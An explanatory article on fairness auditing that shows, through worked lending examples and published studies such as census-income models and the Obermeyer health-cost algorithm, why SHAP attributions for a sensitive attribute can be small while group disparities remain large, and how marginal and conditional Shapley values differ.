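# Why explanation methods can show a sensitive attribute as a weak contributor while group outcome disparities remain large

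## What does a feature attribution measure, and what does a group disparity measure?

A feature attribution measures how much each input to a predictive model, such as income or sex, contributed to a prediction, or on average to all the predictions. A group disparity is a difference between groups in the model's average score, rate of favourable decisions or error rate. An analyst can use both to check whether a model discriminates, but the two can seem to contradict each other. For example, sex may rank near the bottom of the attributions even though the model approves men for loans far more often than women.

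In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) trained a neural network on 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and sex received a relatively small attribution. In the same data, 30.4 percent of men and 10.9 percent of women earned that much, according to *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026). These are rates in the records, not outputs of the network, but any model whose average score for each sex matches the recorded rate will have the same 19.5-point gap between its average scores.

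Researchers use attributions to check whether models rely on sensitive characteristics. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) includes such a check in a study of patients on medication for opioid use disorder. Race had relatively high attributions in the prediction of early discontinuation, while age and ethnicity had lower ones. The study also notes that some features may act as proxies, standing in for a sensitive attribute. How reassuring a low attribution is depends on what it measures.

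### The attribution

Here, a predictive model is a function $f$ that takes a list of values $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ describing one person and returns a number $f(x)$, such as an estimated probability that the person will repay a loan. Each entry in the list is a feature. A sensitive attribute, written $A$, is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that is legally or morally suspect as a basis for unequal treatment. Only some models take $A$ as a feature. The puzzle is sharpest for those models, because the analyst can see that the attribution score for $A$ is small.

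The best-known attribution method for such models is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on an idea from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide a team's earnings among its members when what each one adds depends on who has already joined. His answer was to average what a member adds over every order in which the team could assemble. In SHAP the features are the team, and the earnings are the amount by which one person's prediction differs from the average prediction. The attribution of feature $i$ is

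$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ is any subset that leaves out $i$, and the value function $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The term in square brackets is the change in that expectation when feature $i$ becomes known too. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all the features.

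Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties. The attributions add up to the amount to be divided. Two features that always add the same amount get equal attributions. A feature that never adds anything gets zero. If one game is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. This uniqueness is a large part of SHAP's appeal, but it holds only once $v$ has been chosen. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe that choice as often the most consequential one in the procedure.

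The difficulty is that most models cannot run on a record with blanks in it, so the analyst has to fill the blanks with something. The marginal Shapley value, which users of the SHAP package will meet under the name "interventional", keeps the person's own values for the features in $S$ and fills in the rest from people drawn at random, without regard to the known values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

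where $\bar S$ is the set of missing features and the average runs over a reference data set. (A rival version, the conditional Shapley value, draws the missing features only from people who share the known ones.)

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend drawing values without regard to the known ones, even though this sometimes pairs a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience. They distinguish a person's features in the world from the algorithm's inputs, which are the numbers somebody enters for that person. The output depends only on the inputs. If a clerk entered "male" for a female applicant and left the rest of her record unchanged, the effect on her score would not depend on how sex and work history are related in the population. Marginal Shapley values measure this kind of effect, called model reliance: how much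 the output changes when the value entered for one input changes and the others stay fixed.

For a linear model, where the output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features, the long formula collapses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the marginal Shapley value as

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i),$$

the feature's coefficient times the distance between the person's value and the average value. Nothing else about the data enters.

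These attributions belong to one person's prediction. To rank features for the model as a whole, analysts usually compute them for all $n$ people in a data set, drop the signs and take the mean:

$$I_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \bigl|\phi_i^{(k)}\bigr|.$$

The documentation for SHAP's *bar plot* defines global importance this way, and people tend to mean this average when they say that a feature "ranks low in SHAP". Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten experienced users of interpretability tools for *Summarize with Caution*, and all ten relied on this average somewhere in their work. Dropping the signs is necessary because, for a linear model, the signed attributions average to exactly zero over the reference data, but it means that the bar for sex no longer shows which sex the model favours.

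LIME and permutation importance are well-known alternatives to SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the model's predictions for altered copies of one person's record, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the attributions. Permutation importance applies to the model as a whole. The analyst shuffles one column of the data among the people and measures how much accuracy the model loses.

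### The disparity

A group disparity needs no access to the inside of the model and no list of features. The measure used here, unless another is named, is the demographic parity difference. For a model that returns a score it is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid A=0],$$

the average score in one group minus the average score in the other. The documentation page SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* applies it in this form to a simulated credit model. For yes-or-no decisions, the share of approvals takes the place of the average score. A model satisfies demographic parity, also called statistical parity, when the difference is zero, which *Accept or Deny?* (2025), a study of loan decisions by language models, writes as

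$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A=1) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A=0),$$

with $\hat Y = 1$ for an approval. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) glosses the condition as gender having "no statistical influence on loan approval". The word "statistical" carries a good deal of weight in that phrase. The definition compares two rates, and it is silent on how they came to differ.

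Other measures use the true outcome $Y$, here whether the applicant would repay. Equality of opportunity holds when applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups. Separation is stricter and also requires the same chance of approval across groups for applicants who would default. These are error-rate measures, because rejecting someone who would have repaid is an error. Conditional demographic parity, which also appears in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics*, compares approval rates only among people who match on some chosen feature, such as credit score.

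The choice between them matters because a gap in average scores describes a model's results without explaining them, so it does not by itself show that the model is flawed. If repayment rates truly differ between the groups, even a model that makes no errors will fail demographic parity, as the SHAP documentation points out.

### A lending example

A small invented bank makes the two measurements easy to compare. It has equal numbers of applicants from two groups, $A = 0$ and $A = 1$. Its model uses one other feature, $M$, which is 1 for applicants with a steady job history and 0 for the rest. In group 1, 80 percent have a steady job history; in group 0, 20 percent do. The model's score, which one can think of as an estimated probability of repayment, is

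$$f = 0.30 + 0.02A + 0.40M.$$

Belonging to group 1 adds 0.02 to the score, and a steady job history adds 0.40. Both features average 0.5 over all applicants, and the average score is 0.51.

An applicant from group 1 with a steady job history has a score of 0.72. The two features can be revealed in only two orders. If $A$ comes first, the expected score rises from 0.51 to 0.52, because $M$ is still unknown and stays at its average. Revealing $M$ then raises it to 0.72. If $M$ comes first, the expected score rises from 0.51 to 0.71, and revealing $A$ adds the remaining 0.01. $A$ contributes 0.01 and $M$ contributes 0.20 in both orders, so these are their marginal Shapley values. The linear formula gives the same values, $0.02 \times (1 - 0.5)$ for $A$ and $0.40 \times (1 - 0.5)$ for $M$. They add up to the full difference between 0.51 and 0.72.

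The other applicants differ only in the signs:

| Group ($A$) | Steady job history ($M$) | Share of all applicants | Score | Attribution to $A$ | Attribution to $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.72 | +0.01 | +0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 0.32 | +0.01 | −0.20 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0.70 | −0.01 | +0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.30 | −0.01 | −0.20 |

The global score is therefore 0.01 for $A$ and 0.20 for $M$. On a SHAP bar chart, the bar for $A$ would be one-twentieth as long as the bar for $M$.

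The average score is $0.8 \times 0.72 + 0.2 \times 0.32 = 0.64$ in group 1 and $0.2 \times 0.70 + 0.8 \times 0.30 = 0.38$ in group 0. The demographic parity difference is therefore 0.26, thirteen times the coefficient on $A$.

The contrast is greater if the bank turns scores into decisions by approving everyone who scores above 0.5. It then approves exactly the applicants with a steady job history, who make up 80 percent of group 1 and 20 percent of group 0, a gap of 60 percentage points. Changing only the entry for $A$ would not change any decision, since 0.30 and 0.32 are both below the threshold, and 0.70 and 0.72 are both above it. The marginal Shapley value of $A$ for these decisions is therefore exactly zero.

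Error rates also differ between the groups, even if we generously assume that the scores are perfectly accurate, so that 72 percent of applicants who score 0.72 repay. Under that assumption, the bank approves 90 percent of the applicants who would repay in group 1 and about 37 percent in group 0. Only conditional demographic parity is nearly satisfied. Among people with the same job history, the two groups' scores differ by 0.02 and their approval rates are equal.

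That last comparison shows how the attribution and the disparity differ. An attribution measures how much a feature moves the output for given inputs, and in this example it correctly shows that $A$ moves it very little. A disparity compares two populations whose inputs differ. Members of group 1 are 60 percentage points more likely to have a steady job history, which alone accounts for $0.40 \times 0.60 = 0.24$ of the 0.26 disparity.

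One can see how little the first quantity constrains the second by moving the job histories around and leaving the model alone. Give both groups a 50 percent rate of steady job histories, and the gap in average scores falls to 0.02. Give group 1 all of them and group 0 none, and it rises to 0.42. Swap the original rates, so that group 0 has the 80 percent, and the gap becomes −0.22, in favour of the group that the coefficient on $A$ slightly penalises. In every one of these populations the average of $M$ is still 0.5, so the marginal Shapley values are still ±0.01 and ±0.20 and the bar chart is identical. (The match is exact because this model just adds its terms up. With interactions between the features, the attributions could shift somewhat.)

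A sensitive attribute can also have a large attribution when the groups' average scores are equal. If the model subtracted 0.24 for membership of group 1 instead of adding 0.02, the two averages would be the same, but $A$ would have an attribution of ±0.12, more than half that of $M$. An analyst who looked only at the averages would not see that the model lowers people's scores for being in group 1.

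The arithmetic does not explain why steady job histories are four times as common in group 1, or what the model is doing when it rewards them. One explanation for why $A$ can have a small attribution while the disparity is large is that features such as $M$ correlate with $A$ and receive attribution that might otherwise go to $A$. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists this mechanism as "correlation laundering". Another is mediation, since group membership may have affected people's chances of steady work, so that part of its influence reaches the score through $M$. A third is that the model's reliance on the value entered for $A$ is a different quantity from the causal effect of belonging to one group or the other, and can be small when that effect is large.

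## How can other features carry a disparity that the attribute gets no credit for?

In a linear model, the group disparity splits exactly into one term for each feature. Let the score be

$$f = \beta_0 + \beta_A A + \sum_j \beta_j X_j,$$

where $A$ is 0 or 1 and the $X_j$ are the other features. Now subtract the average score in group 0 from the average score in group 1. The constant cancels. $A$ leaves its coefficient behind, because it goes from 0 to 1. Every other feature leaves its coefficient times the difference between its two group averages:

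$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid A=0] = \beta_A + \sum_j \beta_j \Delta_j, \qquad \Delta_j = \mathbb{E}[X_j \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[X_j \mid A=0].$$

This holds for any data, even when the features are correlated. In the lending example, it gives $0.02 + 0.40 \times 0.60 = 0.26$.

The marginal Shapley values of a linear model depend on the coefficients but not on the group differences $\Delta_j$, so the chart does not show that job history contributes 0.24 to the disparity.

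The identity is exact only for linear models. If a lender's score fell steeply once debts passed some level, two groups with the same average debt could get different average scores, because debts might vary more in one of them. The disparity would still come from how the model treats the features and how they differ between the groups, but differences in the features' averages would no longer capture it.

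### Many weak proxies

Job history is a strong proxy in the example because it predicts an applicant's group correctly 80 percent of the time. A disparity can also build up from features that barely distinguish the groups.

Suppose a second bank, again with two groups of equal size, uses $A$ and 50 yes-or-no features. Each of the 50 adds 0.01 to the score, and 60 percent of group 1 and 40 percent of group 0 have it. $A$ adds 0.02, as before. On a SHAP bar chart, $A$ now comes first with a bar of 0.01, while every other feature has a bar of 0.005. But each of the 50 features contributes $0.01 \times 0.20 = 0.002$ to the disparity. Together they contribute 0.10 and $A$ contributes 0.02, so five-sixths of the 0.12 gap comes from features that all rank below $A$.

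Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) give a real example of a weak proxy in the *Classification* chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. When they wrote, visiting pinterest.com had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One website isn't enough to infer someone's gender, but a classifier can do much better by combining many such correlations from a whole browsing history. The second bank's features behave the same way. Guessing a person's group from one feature is right 60 percent of the time. If the features are independent within each group, counting how many of the 50 a person has and guessing group 1 when the count is above 25 is right about 92 percent of the time.

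In a large set of features, the others usually already contain the information in the sensitive attribute, so a model can recover it without the attribute's own column. Barocas and colleagues call this redundant encoding. Sometimes the information is in features nobody would have suspected, such as photographs of the retina, from which researchers have predicted gender with very high accuracy. Barocas and colleagues also imagine a start-up that predicts income from a person's genome. Its model would probably beat random guessing in a country where ancestry correlates with income, and its developers could not remove ancestry by deleting a few genetic markers.

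### Taking the attribute out

Redundant encoding is the main objection to "fairness through unawareness", the policy of leaving the sensitive attribute out of the model. The lending example shows how little the policy can achieve. Assume that the bank's scores match the true repayment rates, and that the bank deletes $A$ and fits the model again by least squares. Of the people with a steady job history, 80 percent belong to group 1, so their average repayment rate is $0.70 + 0.8 \times 0.02 = 0.716$. For everyone else it is $0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.02 = 0.304$. The new model is

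$$f' = 0.304 + 0.412M,$$

and its disparity is $0.412 \times 0.60 = 0.247$, down from 0.26. $A$ cannot receive any attribution, since it is no longer an input, and 95 percent of the gap is still there.

The coefficient on $M$ has also grown, from 0.40 to 0.412, because job history now does part of the predictive work that $A$ did. In general, a least-squares refit replaces $A$ with the best linear guess at $A$ from the remaining features. The disparity after the refit is

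$$\sum_j \beta_j \Delta_j + R^2 \beta_A,$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variance in $A$ that the remaining features explain. Deleting the attribute leaves the sum untouched and removes only a fraction $1 - R^2$ of the direct term. For the first bank $R^2$ is 0.36. For the second it is about 0.68, so more than two-thirds of the small direct effect survives the deletion, spread over 50 features.

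Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, work through a case in which the shift does more damage. It follows the pattern of redlining, the practice by which some banks denied loans to racial groups on the basis of where they lived. A clerk sets interest rates by salary and race:

$$y = \beta_0 - x_1 - z.$$

Here $x_1$ is the applicant's relative salary, and $z$ encodes race, with positive values for White applicants, who therefore pay less. A third variable, $x_2$, encodes the wealth of the applicant's neighbourhood from the zip code. The clerk ignores it. Suppose that salary has no correlation with race, that zip code correlates with race at $r$, and that all the variables are on a standard scale. A model that learns from the clerk's decisions with all three inputs recovers the clerk's rule. If the lender deletes $z$ and trains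 again, the result is

$$\hat y = \beta_0 - x_1 - r x_2.$$

Zip code had an attribution of zero in the first model. In the new model, its attribution grows with $r$, although zip code never influenced the decisions the model learned from. With $r = 0.6$, the new model keeps 36 percent of the racial gap in interest rates.

Grabowicz and colleagues call this induced discrimination, and they separate it from the ordinary use of a feature that happens to correlate with race. US law allows an employer or lender to use such a feature if there is a business necessity for it. Their proposal is that removing the sensitive attribute should leave the influence of every other feature where it was. The method is simple: train the model with $z$ included, then average its predictions over the values of $z$ in the population,

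$$\hat y(x) = \mathbb{E}_{Z'}\bigl[\hat y(x, Z')\bigr].$$

In the redlining example, this gives a rate that depends on salary alone, and the racial gap disappears. In the lending example, it gives $0.31 + 0.40M$, with a gap of 0.24. This is only slightly smaller than the 0.247 gap from deleting $A$, because nearly all of the original gap came from differences in job history, whether or not group membership contributed to those differences.

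They also tested the idea on simulated data, gradually raising the correlation between one feature and $z$. When they dropped $z$ before training, that feature's SHAP influence rose with the correlation. When they averaged over $z$ instead, the feature's influence stayed the same as in the full model, and the demographic disparity was smaller. The results on three standard data sets (criminal reoffending, German credit and the 1994 census) were more mixed. Most of the established fairness methods achieved smaller disparities than averaging did, but they were significantly less accurate, and they either used the sensitive attribute directly or changed the influence of the features most correlated with it.

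Deleting the attribute can widen a gap. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes a college that relies on recommendation letters from teachers, some of whom write weaker letters for students of one race. A model with access to race can learn that these students later earn better grades than their letters suggest, and it can raise their predictions accordingly. A model without race cannot make this correction. In the linear identity, $\beta_A$ then has the opposite sign to the sum, so removing it leaves more of the sum uncorrected. An auditor who saw a sizeable attribution to race in the first model and none in the second might wrongly prefer the second.

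### Where the cut-off falls

A cut-off can make the gap in decisions much larger than the gap in average scores. This happened at the first bank, where the cut-off was 0.5 and changing $A$ altered no decision. Refitting the model without $A$ also alters no decision, because the new scores, 0.716 and 0.304, fall on the same sides of the cut-off as the scores they replace.

Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, explain that a gap in average scores depends on how far apart people's scores are, while a gap in decisions depends only on the share of each group above the cut-off. They prove that the gap in decisions is at least as large as the gap in actual outcomes if two conditions hold. First, the scores must be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 70 percent of people with a score of 0.7 have the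 good outcome. Second, the favoured group must be at least as common as the other at every score above the cut-off, and no more common at any score below it.

Equal average scores don't guarantee equal approval rates either. If everyone in one group scored 0.51, and the other group split evenly between 0.40 and 0.62, the averages would match, but a cut-off of 0.5 would approve all of the first group and half of the second. Barocas and colleagues point out that approval rates will be equal at any cut-off shared by the groups if the score is statistically independent of the attribute, meaning that the whole distribution of scores is the same in each group.

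A cut-off can also make $A$ decisive even when its coefficient is tiny. Suppose the first bank moves its cut-off to 0.71. Applicants with a steady job history score 0.72 in group 1 and 0.70 in group 0, so the bank now approves 80 percent of group 1 and nobody in group 0. The model has not changed, so SHAP applied to the scores still gives $A$ a bar one-twentieth as long as the bar for $M$. SHAP applied to the decisions gives the two features equal bars of 0.25 each. At this cut-off, deleting $A$ does narrow the gap, from 80 points to 60, because everyone with a steady job history then scores 0.716 and gets a loan. An analyst who wants to explain approvals should therefore compute the attributions for approvals.

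Höltgen and Oliver show why this matters for logistic regression, a very common model for tables of personal data. The model adds up weighted features and passes the total through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. The curve is steepest at a probability of 0.5, the usual cut-off, so a group coefficient that moves one person from 0.90 to 0.95, which looks harmless, would move another from 0.50 to 0.68.

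A model trained on recent census data from New York used only years of education and sex to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000. It predicted that 47.7 percent of men and 21.2 percent of women earned that much. A man needed the equivalent of an associate's degree to get this prediction, while a woman needed a master's. Without sex as an input, the model predicted it for 38.9 percent of men and 44.9 percent of women, since more of the women had advanced degrees. Accuracy fell from 70.0 to 69.9 percent.

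With more features, the effect was smaller but in the same direction. Across two large US census data sets and a Swiss data set on unemployed people, dropping the sensitive attribute reduced the gap in decisions by 15 to 80 percent, and accuracy never fell by as much as 1 percent. In a logistic regression on the census income data, 6.9 percent of all people were women whom the model rejected but would have accepted without the sex coefficient. Accepting them would have narrowed the gap by about 14.5 percentage points.

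These findings count against the view that unawareness achieves nothing. They are consistent with the arithmetic above, because the attribute had a good deal of weight in these models. The coefficient on sex in the census income model was −0.86 before the S-curve, enough to lower a woman's score from 0.70 to 0.50. Deleting $A$ can remove most of the gap when the model relies heavily on $A$ and many people score near the cut-off, but it removes little when $A$ already has little influence on the decisions.

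Even when removing the attribute narrows the gap, some of it usually remains. The Austrian employment service designed a model to decide which job seekers should have access to expensive training, but never put it into use. Gender was one of its inputs. Höltgen and Oliver approximated the model with the Swiss data. Using boosted decision trees, they found that it put 8.3 percent of women and 3.9 percent of men in the group considered too high-risk for training. Without gender, the figures were 6.1 and 4.5 percent. The remaining gap of 1.6 points must come through the other features, because they are the model's only remaining inputs.

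### Attributions and associations in census data

In *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, Grau, Nápoles and colleagues (2023) give the most direct evidence that a sensitive attribute can rank low while its correlates rank high. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on the 1994 census records that Frye and colleagues used. They then compared each feature's global SHAP score with its association with sex, measured from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

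| Feature | Global SHAP score | Association with sex |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status | 0.066 | 0.46 |
| Relationship | 0.055 | 0.65 |
| Capital gain | 0.046 | 0.03 |
| Occupation | 0.040 | 0.42 |
| Hours per week | 0.026 | 0.26 |
| Sex | 0.014 | 1.00 |

Sex ranked ninth of the 14 features, and marital status and relationship ranked first and second. Relationship is strongly associated with sex, as expected given that one of its categories is "husband". Sex accounts for less than 4 percent of the total score of all 14 features, while marital status, relationship and occupation together account for 41 percent.

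Grau and colleagues did not report how often the forest predicted a high income for men and for women, so the disparity in its predictions has to be approximated from other figures. One is the gap in the records themselves, where men's rate of high income is 19.5 points above women's. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, use the same records to represent a bank's credit decisions and measure the disparity as a ratio, with women's rate at 36 percent of men's. In US employment cases, a ratio below 80 percent is traditionally a warning sign. The nearest thing to a published gap for a comparable model is Höltgen and Oliver's 26.5 points in New York, though their data are newer and their model is much simpler.

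The table makes it plausible, but does not prove, that the forest's disparity arises largely through marital status, relationship and occupation. A high SHAP score shows that the model uses a feature, and a strong association with sex shows that the feature differs between the sexes, but neither number has a sign, so they don't show which sex benefits. The forest might give higher scores to values more common among women in one column and to values more common among men in another, and these effects would partly offset each other.

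Grau and colleagues tried to combine the two columns with a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which every feature is a node and each link is weighted by the strength of the association between two features. One person's SHAP values spread along the links until the network settles. For a person whom the forest correctly put in the low-income class, sex was among the least important features by SHAP and the second most important after the spreading. The new ranking reflects association rather than discrimination, because the network does not include outcomes for men and women. Its links also ignore direction, so sex would gain importance in the same way even if the effects of its correlates cancelled out and the two groups had equal scores. The size of the gain also depends on a setting that the analyst chooses.

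Their second data set, 1,000 German credit applications, is a weaker example. Age had a global SHAP score of 0.013 and gender 0.015, against 0.093 for the state of the applicant's checking account. But the checking account had almost no association with either (0.08 with age and 0.03 with gender). The feature most strongly associated with age was time in current employment, at 0.37, and its SHAP score was only 0.012. The forest's predictions therefore depended little on the features that resembled age, so a low attribution for age is more reassuring here than a low attribution for sex in the census data.

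### A health algorithm without race

The best-known case of a disparity in a model without access to the attribute comes from US health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied commercial software that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year. The software used age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs from insurance claims. Its makers had deliberately excluded race, so a SHAP chart of the model would have had no bar for race.

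The researchers compared risk scores with actual health for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile of risk, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above this threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

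The demographic parity difference would not have revealed this disparity. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2, and should have had much higher risk scores. But the average Black patient was at the 52nd percentile of the risk score and the average White patient at the 50th, which on its own looks like a slight advantage for Black patients in getting help. The researchers found the disparity only when they compared patients with the same score.

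The disparity arose because the developers had trained the model to forecast a patient's medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. At the same level of health, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, which Obermeyer and colleagues attributed to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to the way the health system treats Black patients. The model forecast costs about equally well for both races, and so it underestimated how ill Black patients were. This is label bias, a systematic error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups. It differs from redlining by zip code because inputs that predict spending are enough to produce it, without the model inferring anyone's race.

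To test this explanation, the researchers trained new models on the same kind of inputs, again without race, and changed only the outcome being predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7 percent when it predicted active chronic conditions. Their share nearly doubled, but the attribution of race could not have changed because race was in neither model.

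The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the result by repeating the analysis on 3.7 million of its patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients in that data set had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a new target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. They later worked on a better version for a future release of the software.

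### When a correlated feature does no harm

A feature can correlate strongly with the sensitive attribute and still contribute nothing to a disparity. In the linear identity, each term is a product, $\beta_j \Delta_j$, which is zero if either factor is zero. Country of birth comes close to this in the census data of Grau and colleagues. Its association with race was 0.41, by far the highest of any feature, but its SHAP score was 0.003, the lowest of all 14. The forest hardly used it, so it could have carried very little of any racial gap. Conversely, the forest relied heavily on capital gain, which had almost no association with sex.

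The terms can also offset each other. If the first bank added 0.40 for owning a home, and 80 percent of group 0 but only 20 percent of group 1 were homeowners, that term would be −0.24. It would cancel the contribution of job history and leave a gap of 0.02. We therefore can't infer much about the disparity from a list of features that correlate with $A$ without checking which of them the model uses, and in which direction.

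Some data sets have no good proxies for the sensitive attribute. Barocas and colleagues mention studies whose designers pick a few features that are roughly independent of one another. $R^2$ is then close to zero, and deleting $A$ does remove its direct term. They warn that deleting it is not always desirable. The right medication sometimes depends on race, where race correlates with the underlying causes of a disease, and leaving race out of the model may harm the patient.

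A proxy that the model does not use may become harmful after retraining. In the redlining example, zip code had a coefficient of exactly zero while race was among the inputs, but the coefficient became nonzero when the lender removed race and retrained the model.

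## Why do two versions of SHAP disagree about the same model?

All the SHAP values computed so far are marginal, meaning that they fill in an applicant's missing features with values from people drawn at random. Conditional Shapley values, which some authors call "observational", draw only from people who share the applicant's known features. In the lending example, switching to conditional values makes the global score for $A$ almost seven times as large, even though the model, the applicants and their scores stay the same.

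### The conditional calculation

The averaging over orders works as before. Only the value function changes:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

The applicant from group 1 with a steady job history has a score of 0.72. If we learn $A$ first, we now also learn something about job history, because 80 percent of group 1 have a steady one. The expected score rises by 0.13, from 0.51 to $0.30 + 0.02 + 0.40 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, and learning $M$ adds the remaining 0.08. If we learn $M$ first, the expected score rises by 0.206 to 0.716, and $A$ adds only 0.004. Each feature's attribution is the average of its two contributions, which is 0.067 for $A$ and 0.143 for $M$.

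| Group ($A$) | Steady job history ($M$) | $A$, marginal | $A$, conditional | $M$, marginal | $M$, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.01 | +0.067 | +0.20 | +0.143 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.01 | +0.073 | −0.20 | −0.263 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.01 | −0.073 | +0.20 | +0.263 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.067 | −0.20 | −0.143 |
| Mean size over all applicants | | 0.01 | 0.068 | 0.20 | 0.167 |

On a bar chart of conditional values, the bar for $A$ is about two-fifths as long as the bar for $M$, compared with one-twentieth on the marginal chart.

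Now suppose the bank uses the score $0.31 + 0.40M$, which ignores $A$ altogether. The marginal value of $A$ is zero for everyone. The conditional value is +0.06 for everyone in group 1 and −0.06 for everyone in group 0. All of it comes from the step in which $A$ is the first feature to become known:

$$v(\{A\}) - v(\varnothing) = 0.40 \times (0.8 - 0.5) = 0.12.$$

The model has no term for $A$, but it uses $M$, and knowing that someone belongs to group 1 raises the expected value of $M$ from 0.5 to 0.8. In the conditional calculation, $A$ therefore changes the expected prediction when it is added before $M$. It adds nothing once $M$ is known, so its average contribution over the two orders is 0.06. In the marginal calculation, the expected value of $M$ stays at 0.5 whatever $A$ is, so $A$ contributes zero.

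Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the general result for a linear model with two features. If both are on a standard scale and their correlation is $\rho$, it amounts to

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(\beta_1 + \rho\beta_2)\,x_1 + \beta_1\,(x_1 - \rho x_2)\bigr].$$

The first term in the brackets is the step when feature 1 is added first, and the second is the step when it is added after feature 2. With standardized features, the lending example has coefficients of 0.01 and 0.20 and a correlation of 0.6, and the formula reproduces the values 0.067 and 0.073. Setting $\beta_1$ to zero leaves $\rho\beta_2 x_1/2$, which is the earlier 0.06.

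A nonzero attribution to $A$ is consistent with Shapley's rule that a feature that never adds anything gets zero, because the rule applies to the value function $v$ and not to the model $f$. Learning $A$ changes $v$, so $A$ counts as contributing even when the model doesn't use it.

### The case for setting inputs one at a time

The dispute goes back to the original SHAP paper, in which Lundberg and Lee defined the value function as a conditional expectation but found it hard to compute. They approximated it by assuming that the features were independent, which produces the marginal version. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) kept the original definition and developed better estimates of the conditional expectation. They warned that explanations based on the independence assumption "might be very wrong" for strongly dependent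 features, even if the model is linear.

Later that year, Janzing and colleagues replied that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. Changing one entry in a record doesn't change the others, so in their view the missing inputs should be drawn from their usual joint distribution. Their simplest example is a program that returns its first input and ignores its second, run on data in which the two always match. The conditional version gives both inputs the same attribution, 0.25 in size. They consider any credit to the second input an error.

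The experiments run by both sides can't settle the disagreement. Janzing and colleagues used linear models, choosing most of the coefficients at random for simulated data and fitting them for smartphone motion data. They measured error as the distance from $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the marginal version was bound to do well. Aas and colleagues measured error against the conditional value, and their conditional estimates came out ahead. Such tests are useful once one has chosen a definition, because they show how accurately a program computes it.

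### Impossible people

The main objection to the marginal version is that it runs the model on people who could not exist. Frye and colleagues point out that in the census data it can combine "never married" with "husband". Rozenfeld, who favours the marginal version, gives the example of someone under 16 with a driving licence.

Such records can be very common. When *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) drew each column of a Boston housing data set independently, only about 13 percent of the resulting rows were realistic. This procedure breaks more links between features than the marginal Shapley value does, which takes all the missing features from the same person and so keeps their relations to one another. But the marginal version still breaks every link between the missing features and the known ones.

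A model has not been trained on impossible records, so its outputs for them are unreliable, but they still enter the average. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the hypothetical example of an image classifier that tends to label any picture with many blacked-out pixels "dog". The method blacks out pixels to represent missing ones, so the explanation for a photograph of a real dog would partly reflect this tendency.

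Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested both versions on simulated data with known correct explanations. Each record had 20 features that normally agreed with one another, but in outliers the first five disagreed with the rest. The model detected the outliers perfectly, and a correct explanation should have given those five features the five largest attributions. The marginal version failed this test on a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise and on two-thirds at the highest noise level, while the conditional version made far fewer errors. The task suits the conditional version because only the relationships between features make a record an outlier.

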